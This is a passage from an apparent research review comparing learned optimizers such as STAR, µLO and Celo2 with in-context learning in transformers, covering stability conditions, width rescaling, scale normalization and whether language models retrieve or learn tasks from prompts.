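$$\ell(\theta_t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_t - \xi_t)^\top H (\theta_t - \xi_t)$$

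where the matrix $H$ holds the curvatures. The lowest point, $\xi_t$, jumps randomly around zero from step to step, which imitates the noise from computing each gradient on different examples. The optimizer takes an ordinary gradient step with learning rate $\alpha$ and adds a learned step, represented by a matrix $P$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - (\alpha I + P)\,\nabla \ell(\theta_t)$$

Without the noise, the best value of $\theta$ is zero, and each step multiplies $\theta$ by the matrix

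$$A = I - (\alpha I + P)H$$

Training is stable if $A$ shrinks $\theta$ in every direction, which means that all the eigenvalues of $A$ (the factors by which it stretches vectors in certain special directions) lie between −1 and 1. Theorem 1 of the paper gives two conditions that together keep them from leaving this range. For a symmetric $P$, they are

$$-\alpha \le \lambda_{\min}(P) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda_{\max}(P) \le \frac{2}{\lambda_{\max}(H)} - \alpha$$

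where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. According to the first condition, the learned part may push uphill in some direction, as long as the ordinary gradient step is strong enough to outweigh it. The second condition prevents the two steps together from overshooting. Raising $\alpha$ makes the first condition easier to meet and the second one harder.

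The matrix $H$ in their experiments has a curvature of 1.47 in its steepest direction and 0.125 in its flattest, so the second condition becomes $\lambda_{\max}(P) \le 1.36 - \alpha$. Suppose that meta-training has produced a $P$ with eigenvalue 0.5 in the steep direction and −0.2 in the flat one, so that the learned part slowly climbs in the flat direction. Three values of $\alpha$ then give:

| α | First condition | Second condition | Factor per step, steep direction | Factor per step, flat direction |
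|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fails | Holds | 0.26 | 1.025 |
| 0.3 | Holds | Holds | −0.18 | 0.987 |
| 1 | Holds | Fails | −1.21 | 0.900 |

With $\alpha = 0$, the error in the flat direction grows by 2.5% at each step. It is only 3.4 times its starting size after 50 steps, but about 56 billion times after 1,000. Meta-training on short runs would hardly penalize this fault, even though it would ruin a long run.

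Harrison and colleagues made three changes to the 197-weight optimizer and called the result STAR. First, they added a known descent step that combines Adam with a related method that averages gradients over several time spans. The small network controls only the length of this step. Next, they applied strong weight decay to the optimizer's own weights during meta-training, which keeps the learned part small and so helps with the second condition. Finally, they preconditioned the learned step by dividing it by a running average of the gradient's size, as Adam does. In the quadratic model, an idealized version of this preconditioning relaxes the second limit to $2/\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(H)} - \alpha$. If the largest curvature is 100 and $\alpha$ is close to zero, the limit rises from 0.02 to 0.2.

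Harrison and colleagues meta-trained both STAR and the original optimizer to minimize the average loss over 2,000 steps. The original diverged on longer runs, while STAR remained stable for almost a hundred times as many steps. They then took a STAR optimizer meta-trained on only one small classifier of clothing pictures and tried it on 16 other tasks. One was a transformer language model with 175 times as many weights, which they trained for five times as many steps as in meta-training. On the four tasks they show in most detail, the original optimizer diverged every time. With the better of two amounts of weight decay, STAR did about as well as Adam with a tuned learning rate, and sometimes much better.

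The theorem motivates this design but does not guarantee that it works. STAR's learned part is a nonlinear network, not a fixed matrix, and Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how closely neural network training resembles descent on a bowl-shaped loss surface.

### Allowing for width

STAR does nothing specific to handle larger networks, which had caused VeLO so much trouble. Part of the difficulty is that the same change to each weight has a larger effect in a wider layer. A unit in a hidden layer multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If every input is about 1 and an optimizer moves every weight by 0.001 in the useful direction, the sum changes by $0.001n$. This is 0.13 in a layer with 128 inputs and 8.2 in a layer with 8,192, so a step that suits the narrow layer is 64 times too strong in the wide one.

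Thérien and colleagues correct for this by dividing the update by the number of inputs, or fan-in. For weights in hidden layers, the rule of the 197-weight optimizer becomes

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{1}{n}\,\lambda_1 d\, e^{\lambda_2 m}$$

Other layers keep the old rule, with adjustments to the starting weights and the output layer. The scheme adapts the maximal update parametrization, or µP, which other researchers developed to carry Adam's settings over from narrow networks to wide ones. Thérien and colleagues prove that their version meets the requirements of µP for both the small optimizer and VeLO's architecture. The proof assumes that weights and data become aligned during training, so that the small changes add up as in the example instead of cancelling.

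Their experiment is well controlled because they meta-trained both architectures with and without the rescaling, on the same tasks and with the same compute. The tasks were to train image classifiers with widths of 128, 512 and 1,024 for 1,000 steps. They tested the optimizers on 35 tasks that included larger classifiers, vision transformers and language models. Among 32 of these, tasks of the same kind differed only in width, which went up to 8,192 for the classifiers.

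Without the rescaling, the small optimizer diverged on its meta-training task once the network width passed 2,048, but with it the loss kept improving as the networks got wider. The table gives the average rank of six optimizers after 5,000 steps on the widest version of each of five kinds of task.

| Optimizer | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Small optimizer, rescaled (µLO) | 1.6 |
| VeLO architecture, rescaled | 2.0 |
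| Adam with µP | 2.6 |
| AdamW (Adam with weight decay) | 3.8 |
| Small optimizer, not rescaled | 5.2 |
| VeLO architecture, not rescaled | 5.8 |

The comparison with AdamW is somewhat unfair because Thérien and colleagues tuned AdamW only at width 1,024, although they tried more than 500 settings per task. Adam with µP is the better baseline because its settings should carry over to wider networks.

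The rescaling also helped in ways the theory does not cover. When Thérien and colleagues increased the depth from 3 layers to 16, the rescaled optimizers remained stable, while the unrescaled small optimizer diverged immediately on the deep classifier. In runs of 25,000 steps, 25 times the meta-training horizon, the rescaled optimizers steadily lowered the loss on all three tasks. The best unrescaled optimizer made no progress on one task, became unstable on another and diverged after 8,000 steps on the third. Thérien and colleagues suspect that the rescaling helps by keeping the activations at a steady size. VeLO diverged on a long language-model run because its activations grew without limit, which would fit this explanation.

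This is the strongest evidence for built-in structure, because the rescaled and unrescaled optimizers had the same network, tasks and compute. The unrescaled optimizers had also trained on three widths, so a varied training set alone did not teach them to allow for width. Variety did help the rescaled optimizers, though. One meta-trained on three widths did better on wide networks than one meta-trained on a single width, and the difference was visible in longer runs.

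### Separating direction from step size

The Celo optimizers decide separately which way to move each weight and how large the steps should be overall, whereas VeLO makes both decisions together. In *Learning Versatile Optimizers on a Compute Diet*, Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) meta-train the first Celo in two stages. They first meta-train a small network as the update rule and freeze it. Then they meta-train a second network, the scheduler, which outputs one number at each step that multiplies all the updates. The scheduler's only inputs are features of the loss and the run's progress. They left out per-layer statistics because these differ so much from task to task. Meta-training used four classifiers of 8-by-8 images and took 24 GPU-hours.

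They tested Celo on 17 other tasks, for 2,000 steps each. They scored each run by dividing tuned Adam's final loss by the tested optimizer's final loss, so a score above 1 means a lower final loss than Adam's. The overall score is the average of the middle half of the run scores.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full Celo | 1.20 |
| Rule and scheduler trained together | 0.89 |
| Learned rule without a scheduler | 0.99 |
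| Adam's rule with a learned scheduler | 1.06 |
| No rescaled tasks in meta-training | 1.07 |

Training the rule and the scheduler together was worse than leaving the scheduler out. According to Moudgil and colleagues, joint training quickly overfitted to the four tasks.

The last row of the table refers to task augmentation, which VeLO's developers had also used. In each meta-training run, the target network computes with the weights $\tau\theta$ instead of $\theta$, where $\tau$ is a random number between 0.001 and 1,000. It starts from $\theta_0/\tau$, so its first outputs are the same as usual. But the gradient with respect to $\theta$ and the effect of a given change in $\theta$ are both $\tau$ times as large. This turns each of the four tasks into a family of tasks at different scales.

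For Celo2, Moudgil and colleagues dropped the scheduler, which had not transferred to large tasks. The user now chooses a step size $\eta$ and a schedule for it, and the learned rule supplies only the direction. If $u$ is the small network's output for a block of $n$ weights, the update without weight decay is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{u}{\mathrm{rms}(u)}, \qquad \mathrm{rms}(u) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^2}$$

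If the outputs for a block are all 1,000 times too large on an unfamiliar task, the division cancels the error exactly. But the rule can still produce the wrong signs or the wrong relative sizes within a block.

The full version of Celo2 also borrows a step from Muon, a recent hand-designed optimizer. Before the division, it orthogonalizes each weight matrix's update, replacing it with a nearby matrix that is about equally strong in every direction. This amplifies directions that are rare in the gradients. AdamW trains the biases and, in language models, the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens).

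Meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours on the same four tasks. Celo2 then trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times the size of its meta-training tasks, and reached a lower loss than tuned AdamW or VeLO. In a 50,000-step run on ImageNet, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half as many steps. It also matched tuned AdamW on three Atari games, where VeLO stalled at a much lower score.

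### Building updates from known directions

A stricter design lets the learned part choose only among directions already known to be useful. In *Narrowing the Focus*, Kristiansen, Sandler and colleagues (2024) use a small network to mix the directions of Adam and plain gradient descent in each layer and to set the length of the resulting step. They meta-trained it to fine-tune an image classifier in runs of 10 to 500 steps, which took 32 GPUs four days. It also worked in longer runs, and on a different pretrained network with a different set of photographs. But it stores 16 learned numbers for each layer of one architecture, so it can't be applied directly to another.

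Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, published in October 2026, allow only combinations of past gradients. Their optimizer stores the latest gradient, an average over the few steps before it, an average over a longer stretch before that, and so on, with the stretches roughly doubling in length. For each group of up to 256 weights, the update is

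$$\Delta\theta = -s \sum_h a_h S_h, \qquad a_h \ge 0, \quad \sum_h a_h = 1, \quad 0 < s < 2$$

where the $S_h$ are the stored averages. A network with 37,389 weights of its own chooses the coefficients $a_h$ and the scale $s$. The formula implies that no step can be longer than twice the longest stored average, whatever the network outputs. The 197-weight optimizer has no such limit.

Choi and colleagues meta-trained it in 0.87 GPU-hours on four networks with at most 8,450 weights, in runs of 160 steps. They compared it with other optimizers on 12 new tasks: two small language models, a vision transformer and nine graph networks. The table gives the average improvement over Adam at its default settings.

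| Optimizer | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Gradient-history optimizer | +5.3% |
| VeLO | +4.5% |
| Gradient descent with momentum, tuned for each task | +3.7% |
| Adam, tuned for each task | +2.9% |
| µLO | +0.4% |
| Celo2 | −6.0% |

The top figure is partly due to Adam, which trained the embeddings and output layer of the two language models. When the gradient-history optimizer trained every weight, it did slightly better than default Adam on one model and slightly worse on the other. It also remained usable over 250,000 steps, more than 1,500 times the length of its meta-training runs.

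Choi and colleagues also report that it matched Adam on BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million weights. This result is much less informative because neither optimizer appears to have trained the model properly. Both ended with a loss of 7.41, whereas a model with 4 million weights reached about 3.5 on the same kind of task.

VeLO came second without any tuning and was the best of these optimizers on the vision transformer, which is some evidence in favour of broad training. But all 12 networks have fewer than 7 million weights, well within the range where VeLO was already known to do well.

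### Do these optimizers simply learn less?

A sceptic could say that these designs generalize better because less of them is learned. Adam, which has no learned parts, transfers well once someone has tuned its learning rate. The objection applies most strongly to Celo2, because a person again chooses the step size and schedule, Muon supplies the orthogonalization, and AdamW trains some of the weights.

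Step size matters. Moudgil and colleagues tried seven learning rates for Celo2 on each language task. The best was 0.000464 for a model with 30 million weights and 23 times smaller, 0.00002, for one with 1.3 billion. AdamW's best learning rate fell about a hundredfold over the same range, so Celo2 is not unusually sensitive. But an optimizer that sets its own step size, like VeLO, would have to make this adjustment without having trained such a large model.

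The poor result for Celo2 in Choi and colleagues' comparison probably has the same cause. They ran Celo2 on the vision transformer and the graph networks with a constant learning rate of 0.001. This was the highest value Moudgil and colleagues had tried, and they had found it too high for language models. For their own vision transformer, Moudgil and colleagues had settled on 0.000046. With the untuned rate, the vision transformer trained with Celo2 got 16% of the test images right, compared with 25% for default Adam and 35% for VeLO.

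Moudgil and colleagues isolated the learned rule's contribution by comparing Celo2 with Muon on a language model with 124 million weights. Celo2 orthogonalized its learned update and Muon its running average of gradients, but the two versions were otherwise identical. Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but the difference in final loss was negligible (3.35588 for Celo2 and 3.35636 for Muon). Celo2's default version, which lacks a scaling factor taken from a variant of Muon, finished slightly behind at 3.368.

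The borrowed parts do not explain Celo2's stability, however. A simpler version, Celo2-base, uses the learned rule for every weight, without orthogonalization or AdamW, and it also trained the 124-million-weight model stably. Moudgil and colleagues changed one ingredient of this version at a time and measured the loss on the 30-million-weight language model, with the learning rate tuned in each case:

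| Version of Celo2-base | Loss |
|---|---|
| Standard | 3.812 |
| Rule also learns a magnitude, as in older designs | 3.900 |
| No output normalization | 3.961 |
| Output normalization added only after meta-training | 3.992 |
| No rescaled tasks in meta-training | 4.417 |

Output normalization helped only if the rule had trained with it. Removing the rescaled tasks did about four times as much damage as removing output normalization. This is a problem for the structural view, since rescaling tasks broadens the training set. But it broadens the set in only one respect and takes very little effort. The designers could do it so easily because they knew that scale was likely to change.

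The objection is much weaker against µLO, because the rescaled and unrescaled optimizers learn exactly the same amount and nobody tunes a step size for either. The first Celo also holds up well against it. With the same kind of learned scheduler, its learned rule scored 1.20, compared with 1.06 for Adam's rule.

The evidence from STAR is mixed. Harrison and colleagues compared full STAR with a version that only adjusts the length of the known descent step and has no free learned part. Both were usually more stable than the original optimizer on unfamiliar tasks. Neither was consistently better, although full STAR did much better on a few tasks. The known step therefore seems to account for most of STAR's robustness, while the learned part sometimes adds speed.

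Choi and colleagues' ablations suggest that structure alone is not always enough to prevent divergence. They fixed the scale $s$ at 1 and trained a vision transformer with either the learned coefficients or equal ones. All three runs with learned coefficients finished, while all three with equal coefficients diverged. No expert would choose equal coefficients, so this does not show that the coefficients have to be learned. But the form of the update does allow coefficients that make training diverge, and in this case the learned ones did not.

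### Building scale into in-context learning

The same idea can be applied to regression prompts. Let $M$ be any trained model that predicts an output from the example inputs $x$, the example outputs $y$ and a query, and let $s$ be the root mean square of the outputs in the prompt. Define a new predictor that divides the outputs by $s$ first and multiplies the answer by $s$ afterwards:

$$\tilde{M}(x, y, x_{\text{query}}) = s\, M(x,\; y/s,\; x_{\text{query}})$$

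If all the outputs in the prompt become $c$ times as large, so does $s$. The model $M$ then receives the same numbers as before, and the final prediction correctly becomes $c$ times as large, however $M$ was trained. The inputs, including the query, can be divided by their own typical size in the same way. For linear functions, this only multiplies the hidden weights by a constant, and dividing the outputs by $s$ removes that constant. Least squares predictions already scale correctly without these steps.

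Normalization has a different effect in a standard transformer than in Celo2. Celo2 normalizes each step separately, and the user's step size then restores a suitable scale. Steps also add up, so 1,000 steps with a typical size of 0.001 can move a weight by as much as 1. In a transformer, nothing restores the scale of the prompt after the final normalization, so that normalization caps the model's predictions. Naim and colleagues point out that normalization inside the network does not impose this cap, because each layer adds its output to an unnormalized running total.

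*Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024) conjectures that the model sets the cap by memorizing the largest and smallest values from its training data and using them as limits. It also notes similar limits in transformers with linear attention, so softmax is probably not the cause.

When von Oswald and colleagues put layer normalization before a linear attention layer, the layer did worse than gradient descent on familiar prompts. They speculate that the normalization could still improve results on larger inputs and outputs by acting as a kind of data normalization.

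Naim and colleagues tried almost exactly the remedy in the formula. They divided the outputs in each prompt by the scale of those outputs, then multiplied the prediction by the same scale. They report that this changed the size of the errors but did not remove the failure. The result is puzzling for their main test, which drew the coefficients from a wider range. Coefficients between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$ are $\sigma$ times coefficients between −1 and 1, so after an exact division the prompts should have the same distribution at every $\sigma$, and the relative error should not change. Perhaps the division was only approximate, or the remaining failure was in the raw errors or under shifts in the inputs. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence against building in scale.

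### Adjusting the attention temperature

Apart from designs that repeat the same layers, researchers have tested few changes to transformers specifically for in-context learning under distribution shift. Changing the attention temperature, $\tau$, is one that has helped. Attention divides its match scores by $\tau$ before the softmax, so a higher temperature spreads the weight more evenly over the examples. The original transformer fixed $\tau$ at the square root of the key dimension. Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, keep the trained weights and change only $\tau$ at test time.

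They analyze linear regression with a single attention layer and a simplified softmax, in the limit of many dimensions and long prompts. The expected error takes the form

$$\text{error}(\tau) = \frac{a}{\tau^2} - \frac{b}{\tau} + c \qquad \text{with its minimum at} \qquad \tau = \frac{2a}{b}$$

Here $a$, $b$ and $c$ depend on the trained weights and on the test distribution of inputs, hidden weights and noise. The formula can correct the fixed step size of the one-layer transformer discussed earlier, whose predictions become four times too large when all the inputs double. On long prompts without noise, this doubling raises $a$ 64-fold and $b$ 16-fold, so the best temperature becomes four times as high. Dividing the scores by four corrects the predictions exactly, which the transformer did not learn to do in training.

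A single temperature cannot correct every change in the inputs. Suppose there are two input directions and the inputs double in only one. Without an adjustment, the squared error is about seven times the error from guessing zero. The best temperature, 3.8 times the old one, reduces it to about 11% of the error from guessing zero. But the layer then estimates the hidden weight in the unchanged direction at only a quarter of its true value. Least squares would estimate both weights correctly.

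Changing the temperature does not help with larger hidden weights either. If all the weights become $c$ times as large and there is no noise, $a$ and $b$ both grow by a factor of $c^2$, and the best temperature stays the same. This agrees with Naim and colleagues' finding that flattening a trained model's attention did not restore its accuracy on larger coefficients.

Demir and Doğan also point out that softmax attention is less sensitive than linear attention to shifts in the average of the inputs, because softmax weights always sum to 1. If every example input moves by the same amount, each example's match score with a given query changes by the same constant, which leaves the softmax weights unchanged. The protection is incomplete because the query usually moves as well, which changes the scores by different amounts. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz's transformers, for example, still failed when the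 average moved far enough.

Demir and Doğan tested the idea on two language models, GPT-2 and Llama2-7B, using question-answering prompts with noisy examples. Adjusting the temperature improved the answers. The best temperature depends on the shift, so someone has to estimate it for each task, as with Celo2's step size. Demir and Doğan relate the best temperature to the average and spread of the match scores, which a model already computes, so a future design might be able to set the temperature from the prompt.

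## The view that the comparison misleads

Nearly all the transformers discussed so far learned only regression, whereas language models learn from text. Sceptics of the comparison think this difference makes learned optimizers a poor guide to language models. Their first objection is that a language model may not learn anything from its prompt.

### Identifying a known task

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, give the example of the prompt "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, USA → ?". The answer comes from the language model's weights, and the examples only help it identify which task from pretraining the user wants. These two examples fit both capitals and largest cities, whereas "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul" would have indicated largest cities.

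Such clues can matter a great deal. Tong and colleagues gave a 235-billion-parameter language model eight pairs of countries and sports, then asked for the sport of another country. The model got 60% right when the examples pointed to one rule, and 20% when they fit several rules.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, prove that identification can work with a modest number of examples. In their account, each passage of pretraining text comes from one of many hidden tasks $\phi$, and no label reveals which. A prompt $p$ then contains $k$ examples of one of these tasks, $\phi^*$. As with regression, the ideal predictor averages over all the tasks:

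$$P(y \mid p, x) = \frac{\sum_\phi P(\phi)\, P_\phi(p, x, y)}{\sum_\phi P(\phi)\, P_\phi(p, x)}$$

Each new example typically lowers the ratio $P_\phi(p)/P_{\phi^*}(p)$ for every wrong task $\phi$, so the ratio shrinks exponentially with $k$. If each example halves it, 20 examples reduce it to about a millionth. The right task then dominates both sums. The proof assumes that every task has some minimum share of the pretraining text, that tasks differ enough from one another, that no token is impossible, and that the text before a line break is nearly independent of the text after it.

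The result holds even if someone flips the labels in the prompt at random. Each example in this set-up is a long input followed by a one-token label, so the inputs supply most of the clues about the task. For example, a film review with the wrong verdict still looks like part of a sentiment task.

A learned optimizer has no such shortcut. VeLO's weights contain no crystal energies, so when it trained a network to predict them, all the progress had to come from the data. If in-context learning is mostly identification, its typical error is choosing the wrong task, which has little in common with an optimizer taking a step of the wrong size.

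But Wies and colleagues assume that the user's task is in the pretraining mixture. They show that identifying the task is enough for known tasks and leave new ones as an open question.

### Evidence of recognition and of learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated the two abilities by changing the labels in prompts from 16 classification datasets. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models. In one version they randomized the labels, so a model could only recognize the task. In the other they gave no instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, reassigned for every prompt, so the model had to learn which number stood for which label.

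With random labels, accuracy hardly depended on the size of the model or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 points with eight examples. When arbitrary numbers replaced the labels, small models did poorly, but large ones improved as examples were added. At 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well as they did with ordinary labels. The improvement was smaller on the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

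Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Learning vs Retrieval*, found a similar mixture of retrieval and learning in numerical prediction. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 3 to estimate used-car prices, insurance costs and students' chances of admission. With 10 examples, the models did much better when the prompt used the quantities' real names (such as "mileage") than when it used "Feature 1" and "Feature 2". With 100 examples, the difference nearly disappeared. When random numbers replaced the true outputs, more examples made the predictions worse, so the models were using the outputs. Nafar and colleagues describe a spectrum from retrieval to learning, in which more examples move a model towards learning.

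The balance between stored knowledge and learning from the prompt also depends on the task. *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) compared three language models with simple classifiers that could learn only from the examples in the prompt. One of these was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the most similar examples. With ten examples, it got 88% right on news topics, and the language models got 88% or 89%. On film reviews it got 72%, and they got between 90% and 93%. The extra 18 to 21 points probably come from stored knowledge.

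Learning new labels, however, is weaker evidence than it appears. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might be mapping the examples back to concepts from pretraining, which would be an advanced form of recognition. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, tested this possibility with small transformers. The transformers were trained to compute a linear function of the input, then look up the label that earlier examples had attached to the result. After training on enough different labels, a transformer could handle labels it had never encountered. But it failed when the hidden function became quadratic, even with the right label in the prompt.

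### Why retrieval is no reassurance

If a language model only chooses among tasks from its pretraining, VeLO's failures would be poor evidence about how the model fails, but there would be more reason to worry about new tasks. A learned optimizer receives fresh gradients from the actual task at every step, so even a mediocre update rule gets corrective feedback. This is probably part of why VeLO could train types of network that were missing from its meta-training. A model that only chooses among known tasks cannot do better than the nearest one, and more examples only strengthen that choice.

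A retriever's tolerance of wrong labels protects a user who makes a few mistakes in the prompt. But a user who deliberately reverses the usual labels needs the model to take them literally, and a retriever would treat them as mistakes.

### The dispute over gradient descent

The exact parallel between the two kinds of system, in which both learn a step size and keep it when the scale changes, depends on the claim that transformers run gradient descent on their prompts. von Oswald and colleagues limited their version of this claim to regression. A forum post, *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, argues that the evidence is weak beyond a single linear layer. It focuses on sensitivities, meaning how the output changes when the input changes. The sensitivities of one linear layer match those of gradient descent perfectly, but those of deeper models match only if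 plain gradient descent is replaced with GD++, a variant that transforms the inputs and has an extra parameter to tune. The post objects that this extra freedom makes a match easier to find, though a commenter replied that GD++ closely resembles what gradient descent does on linear regression.

The post is harsher about a 2022 paper by Dai and colleagues, which claims that GPT models secretly perform gradient descent. The paper rewrites linear attention as starting weights plus an update, and calls the update a "meta-gradient". According to the post, the paper never identifies what function this is the gradient of. The paper also reports that these updates resemble fine-tuning updates more than they resemble random ones, but any two changes that improve a model may resemble each other more than they resemble noise.

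Later work puts the link between prompts and weight changes on firmer ground, but it does not settle the dispute. *Learning without training* (2025) treats the effect of a prompt on a transformer block as an implicit change to the block's weights, and describes the successive changes as a kind of gradient descent. The basic identity is simple. Let $z$ be the input that a weight matrix $W$ receives without the examples, and $z_C$ the input it receives with them. Then

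$$W z_C = (W + \Delta W)\, z, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{W (z_C - z)\, z^\top}{\lVert z \rVert^2}$$

*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a version of the identity for blocks like those in Google's Gemma models. The identity is exact, but it holds for any $z_C$, including one that makes the answer worse, so it is not by itself evidence that the model is reducing its error on the examples.

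Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that the claim that a transformer's weights can be set to run gradient descent is easily confused with the claim that ordinary training on text produces such weights. The regression results support only the first claim, and they give several reasons to doubt the second.

One weak objection concerns the weights themselves. In LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, von Oswald and colleagues' construction would require matrices with 4,096 ones and about 67 million zeros, and the real matrices are nothing like this. But the constructed layer would also have few zeros if its activations were written in different coordinates.

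The order of the examples is a better test. Gradient descent on the average loss gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA-7B's predictions changed when Shen and colleagues reordered the prompt. They changed more than those of a model fine-tuned with Adam or on one example at a time, although both methods also depend on order.

Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the same examples they put in its prompts. Fine-tuning and prompting led the model to favour different words and produced different accuracy. On news topics, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%. They could not check every part of the network for a hidden model that gradient descent might be updating, so they call the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent an open hypothesis rather than a refuted one.

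In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on invented languages with artificial grammars, which the models could not have seen before. They gave 18 open models up to 1,024 sample strings, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. A model passed if it gave grammatical strings a higher probability than slightly corrupted ones. Fine-tuning worked better when the test strings came from the training language. When they came from a different language, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only if the two languages were similar. The probabilities that the two methods gave to individual strings agreed when each had partly learned the language, but diverged as they improved. The methods evidently differ, but here they had similar limits under distribution shift.

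Doubts that inner learning algorithms run gradient descent probably weaken the comparison less than they appear to, because learned optimizers don't run plain gradient descent either. The general argument for similar failures requires only that training fits a procedure to its training tasks, and Goddard and colleagues' transformers specialized in a narrow range of tasks regardless of which algorithm they used. Narnoli and Surdeanu found that language models agreed slightly more with nearest-neighbour classifiers than with logistic regression, a simple method that gradient descent can train. But a procedure that compares examples needs a measure of similarity, and if that measure comes from training, it can fail on unfamiliar inputs, as it did in Deng and colleagues' lookup layer. The critics do remove the basis for the specific prediction about step sizes, at least for language models.

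### Two very different machines

A learned optimizer may have only 197 weights and run for thousands of steps, while a language model has billions of weights and outputs its predictions directly. These differences matter, but neither rules out similar failures. VeLO was far larger than the 197-weight optimizer and still failed outside its training range. Not all the failures take thousands of steps to appear, since the loss jumped as soon as VeLO took over a half-trained network.

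A more serious difference is that language models can reason in words and run code. A language model that recognizes a regression problem can write a program that calls least squares, and the program will be accurate at any scale, even if the model's own layers handle large numbers badly. The learned optimizers described so far have no comparable way to bypass their own update rule.

Tong and colleagues analyze what reasoning in steps can achieve. Even if a whole task was absent from pretraining, a model may be able to solve it as a chain of $K$ familiar ones. After $N$ worked demonstrations, the error is at most

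$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left( \beta_k e^{-\alpha_k N} + \varepsilon_k \right)$$

Here $\alpha_k$ measures how quickly the demonstrations identify step $k$, $\beta_k$ covers difficulties that don't depend on $N$, and $\varepsilon_k$ measures how far the real model departs from the ideal predictor. More demonstrations shrink only the first term. With 20 steps and an $\varepsilon_k$ of 0.01 at each, the bound cannot fall below 0.2. A single unfamiliar step can also make the whole chain fail.

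The theorem takes the plan as given, but a bad plan can be worse than none. Tong and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights on six-digit addition and then tested it on seven-digit sums. One plan broke each sum into operations the model had practised. Another required seven-digit additions along the way, and the model did worse with it than when it answered directly. The model also learned in training how to choose a plan and when to write a program, and it may choose badly on an unfamiliar problem. Reasoning models still have gaps of this kind. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that the best of them had some success applying a structure from the prompt when it was laid out along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids.

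### A test for learning

Retrieval and learning make different predictions about a task outside the training set. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of training tasks and $d(\tau, \tau^*)$ the error from using task $\tau$ when the true task is $\tau^*$. As the number of examples grows,

$$\text{error of a retriever} \;\to\; \min_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} d(\tau, \tau^*), \qquad \text{error of a learner} \;\to\; 0$$

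apart from unavoidable noise. The Bayesian predictor that settled on $w = 3$ when the true weight was 4 was a retriever in this sense.

A flat curve does not show that a model is retrieving rather than learning, because learners also level off when there is nothing more to learn. Nafar and colleagues' language models gained little from more than 100 examples, but standard regression methods performed about as well as the models at that point. The test therefore needs an ordinary learning method as a control. It also needs a task that is certain to be new, which is hard to guarantee for a model trained on much of the internet.

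Wang and colleagues ran the test on small transformers whose training they controlled. They trained one on linear functions, one on quadratic functions and one on small neural networks, then tested each on the other two kinds. In these tests, each transformer's error levelled off at about the error of a model from its training class fitted to the same examples by gradient descent. The error of the transformer trained on linear functions also spiked at 20 examples, the number of input dimensions, as is known to happen in linear regression. The transformers were learners within their training class, since they found weights they had not seen in training, but they behaved like retrievers when tested on functions outside it.

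Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, came closest to running the full test on a language model. They tested LLaMA2-70B on three text classification tasks. When they replaced the answers with unfamiliar strings, the model's score rose from near chance to over 80% as they added examples. When they transformed the input texts instead, its score stayed at or below chance up to the longest prompt it could take. Logistic regression on word counts scored about 50% on the transformed texts, against 41% for guessing, so the texts still contained a weak pattern that could be learned.

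Li and colleagues think the model handled the new answers by combining two familiar tasks, first judging a review as positive, for example, and then translating "positive" into the new string. When it had to learn only the translation step, it scored about 93%. This complicates the test, because a retriever that can combine known tasks will keep improving on many tasks that look new. Nafar and colleagues also dispute the failure on transformed inputs, and report that newer models do learn under similar conditions.

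In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) measured learning from changed inputs more sensitively. They replaced some words in each prompt with unrelated ones. In one version, a word always had the same substitute, so a learner could work out the code. In the control, each occurrence had a random substitute. The same words stayed intact in both, so any advantage of the consistent code should come from learning it. The table gives this advantage, in percentage points of accuracy, for a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights.

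| Task | 5 examples | 20 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 4.7 | 7.6 | 10.1 |
| Film reviews | 2.6 | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| Choosing how a passage continues | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

On the reviews, the advantage from the consistent code grew with more examples, as it should if the model is learning from them. On the other two tasks it stayed small or shrank. Fang and colleagues replaced fewer words in those tasks, which left less to decode, so their results are weak evidence of retrieval. A model with 70 billion weights was more accurate overall, but its advantage from the consistent code was no larger.

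The result was worse with an entirely new rule. Wang and colleagues used a random linear rule to assign words to ten classes, and Llama-3-8B's accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing. The rule was learnable, because a small transformer trained on the task could do it. Llama-3-8B did much better when the prompt repeated the same word-class pairs and it only had to look up the answer.

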